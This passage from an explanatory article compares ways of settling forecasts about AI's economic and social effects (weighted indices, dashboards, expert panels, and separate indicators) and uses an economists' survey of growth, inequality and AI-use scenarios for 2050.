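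Governments could choose the weights, but they might favour whatever was improving under their own policies. Researchers could instead ask the public how much growth they would give up for a more satisfying life. People would disagree, and the average answer might change as AI changed their lives. Fixing the weights beforehand would let forecasters settle a bet, but it would not show that the weights were right. A high score could also hide a serious loss, for example if a boom in output outweighed the end of free elections. To guard against this, designers could require a minimum score in every area, although the index would then work much like a set of thresholds.

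### Dashboards

A dashboard reports the measures separately, so nobody has to set weights. The survey shows why this could be useful. The table gives the economists' median forecasts for around 2050 after slow and after rapid AI progress.

| Measure for the United States | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Labour's share of business output, excluding farms | 52% | 45% |
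| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 73% | 80% |
| Average life satisfaction (0–10) | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 25% | 62% |
| Electricity used by AI | 5% | 15% |

Measures of AI use separate the scenarios much more clearly than growth does. The gap in growth is 1.5 percentage points, while the economists' interval for the rapid scenario alone is six points wide. Growth of 2.5% in the late 2040s would therefore be weak evidence about which scenario had occurred. A high share of working hours assisted by AI would show that AI had become part of most jobs, but not whether anyone was better off.

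A dashboard of measures, unlike a single criterion, doesn't give a yes-or-no answer. If growth rises, satisfaction falls and wealth becomes more concentrated, each forecaster can point to the measure that supports their prediction. Forecasters could prevent this by publishing a separate prediction for each measure in advance.

Separate predictions still don't show how likely the changes are to occur together. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance to much faster growth and a 30% chance to a large loss of political freedom, the chance of both could be anything from zero, if they never occur together, to 30%, if they always do. Asking for forecasts within shared scenarios, as Karger and colleagues did, recovers some of this information but makes the survey longer and more tiring.

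### Judgment by a panel

An expert panel covers the most, because its members can consider changes that nobody thought to measure in advance, such as a new form of government or an illness that AI has made harmless. They can also disregard growth caused by a war or an accounting change. LEAP's AGI question and the three-scenario question both rely on panels for this reason.

Forecasters then have to predict opinions as well as events. In June 2025, an earlier group of experts estimated on average that 22% of panel members would choose the rapid scenario at the end of 2030. The economists' 14% in the later survey was a different quantity, the chance that more members would choose the rapid scenario than either of the others. If forecasters were certain that 22% of the panel would choose it, they should give it no chance of winning, since with three options the winner needs more than a third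 of the votes. If it received 34% of the votes and the others 33% each, it would win even though about two thirds of the panel chose another scenario.

A panel's standards may also change over time. Experts who have used very capable AI for ten years may set a higher standard for "AGI" than experts who are new to it. Written definitions, a fixed way of choosing members and published reasons would reduce this problem but not remove it. Panels also work poorly for the worst outcomes, because the panel members might not survive a catastrophe.

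### A separate measure for each purpose

Trammell would choose a different indicator for each question, such as energy use for resource consumption and a version of the measure he developed with Jones for welfare. He thinks most such variables are only loosely connected across the possible paths of technology, so a forecast of one can't replace a forecast of another.

The economists' views on policy support this approach, because even they had aims other than output and employment in mind when they judged what to do about AI. Karger and colleagues asked them how six policies would affect growth and labour force participation by 2030, and whether the government should adopt each one. They expected better unemployment insurance to have no effect on either, yet 62% supported it, and some valued it because it would make society more stable. Only 14% supported a job guarantee, although the economists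 expected it to raise participation more than any other policy.

A finance ministry planning its tax revenue should forecast GDP, and a college deciding which courses to offer should forecast employment by occupation. A government worried about cyberattacks should follow capability tests and incidents, since economic growth could take years to change. Asking separate questions like these can cover far more than a single growth threshold, and many of the answers are just as easy to check.

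Forecasts of specific indicators don't give the single date that people want when they ask when AGI will arrive. Two forecasters can't compare their overall timelines if one predicts energy use and the other employment. And some questions, such as how welfare or national power is changing, have no indicator yet that could reliably settle a bet. For these, a panel with a written definition may be the best way to decide, even though forecasters will partly be predicting how its members vote.
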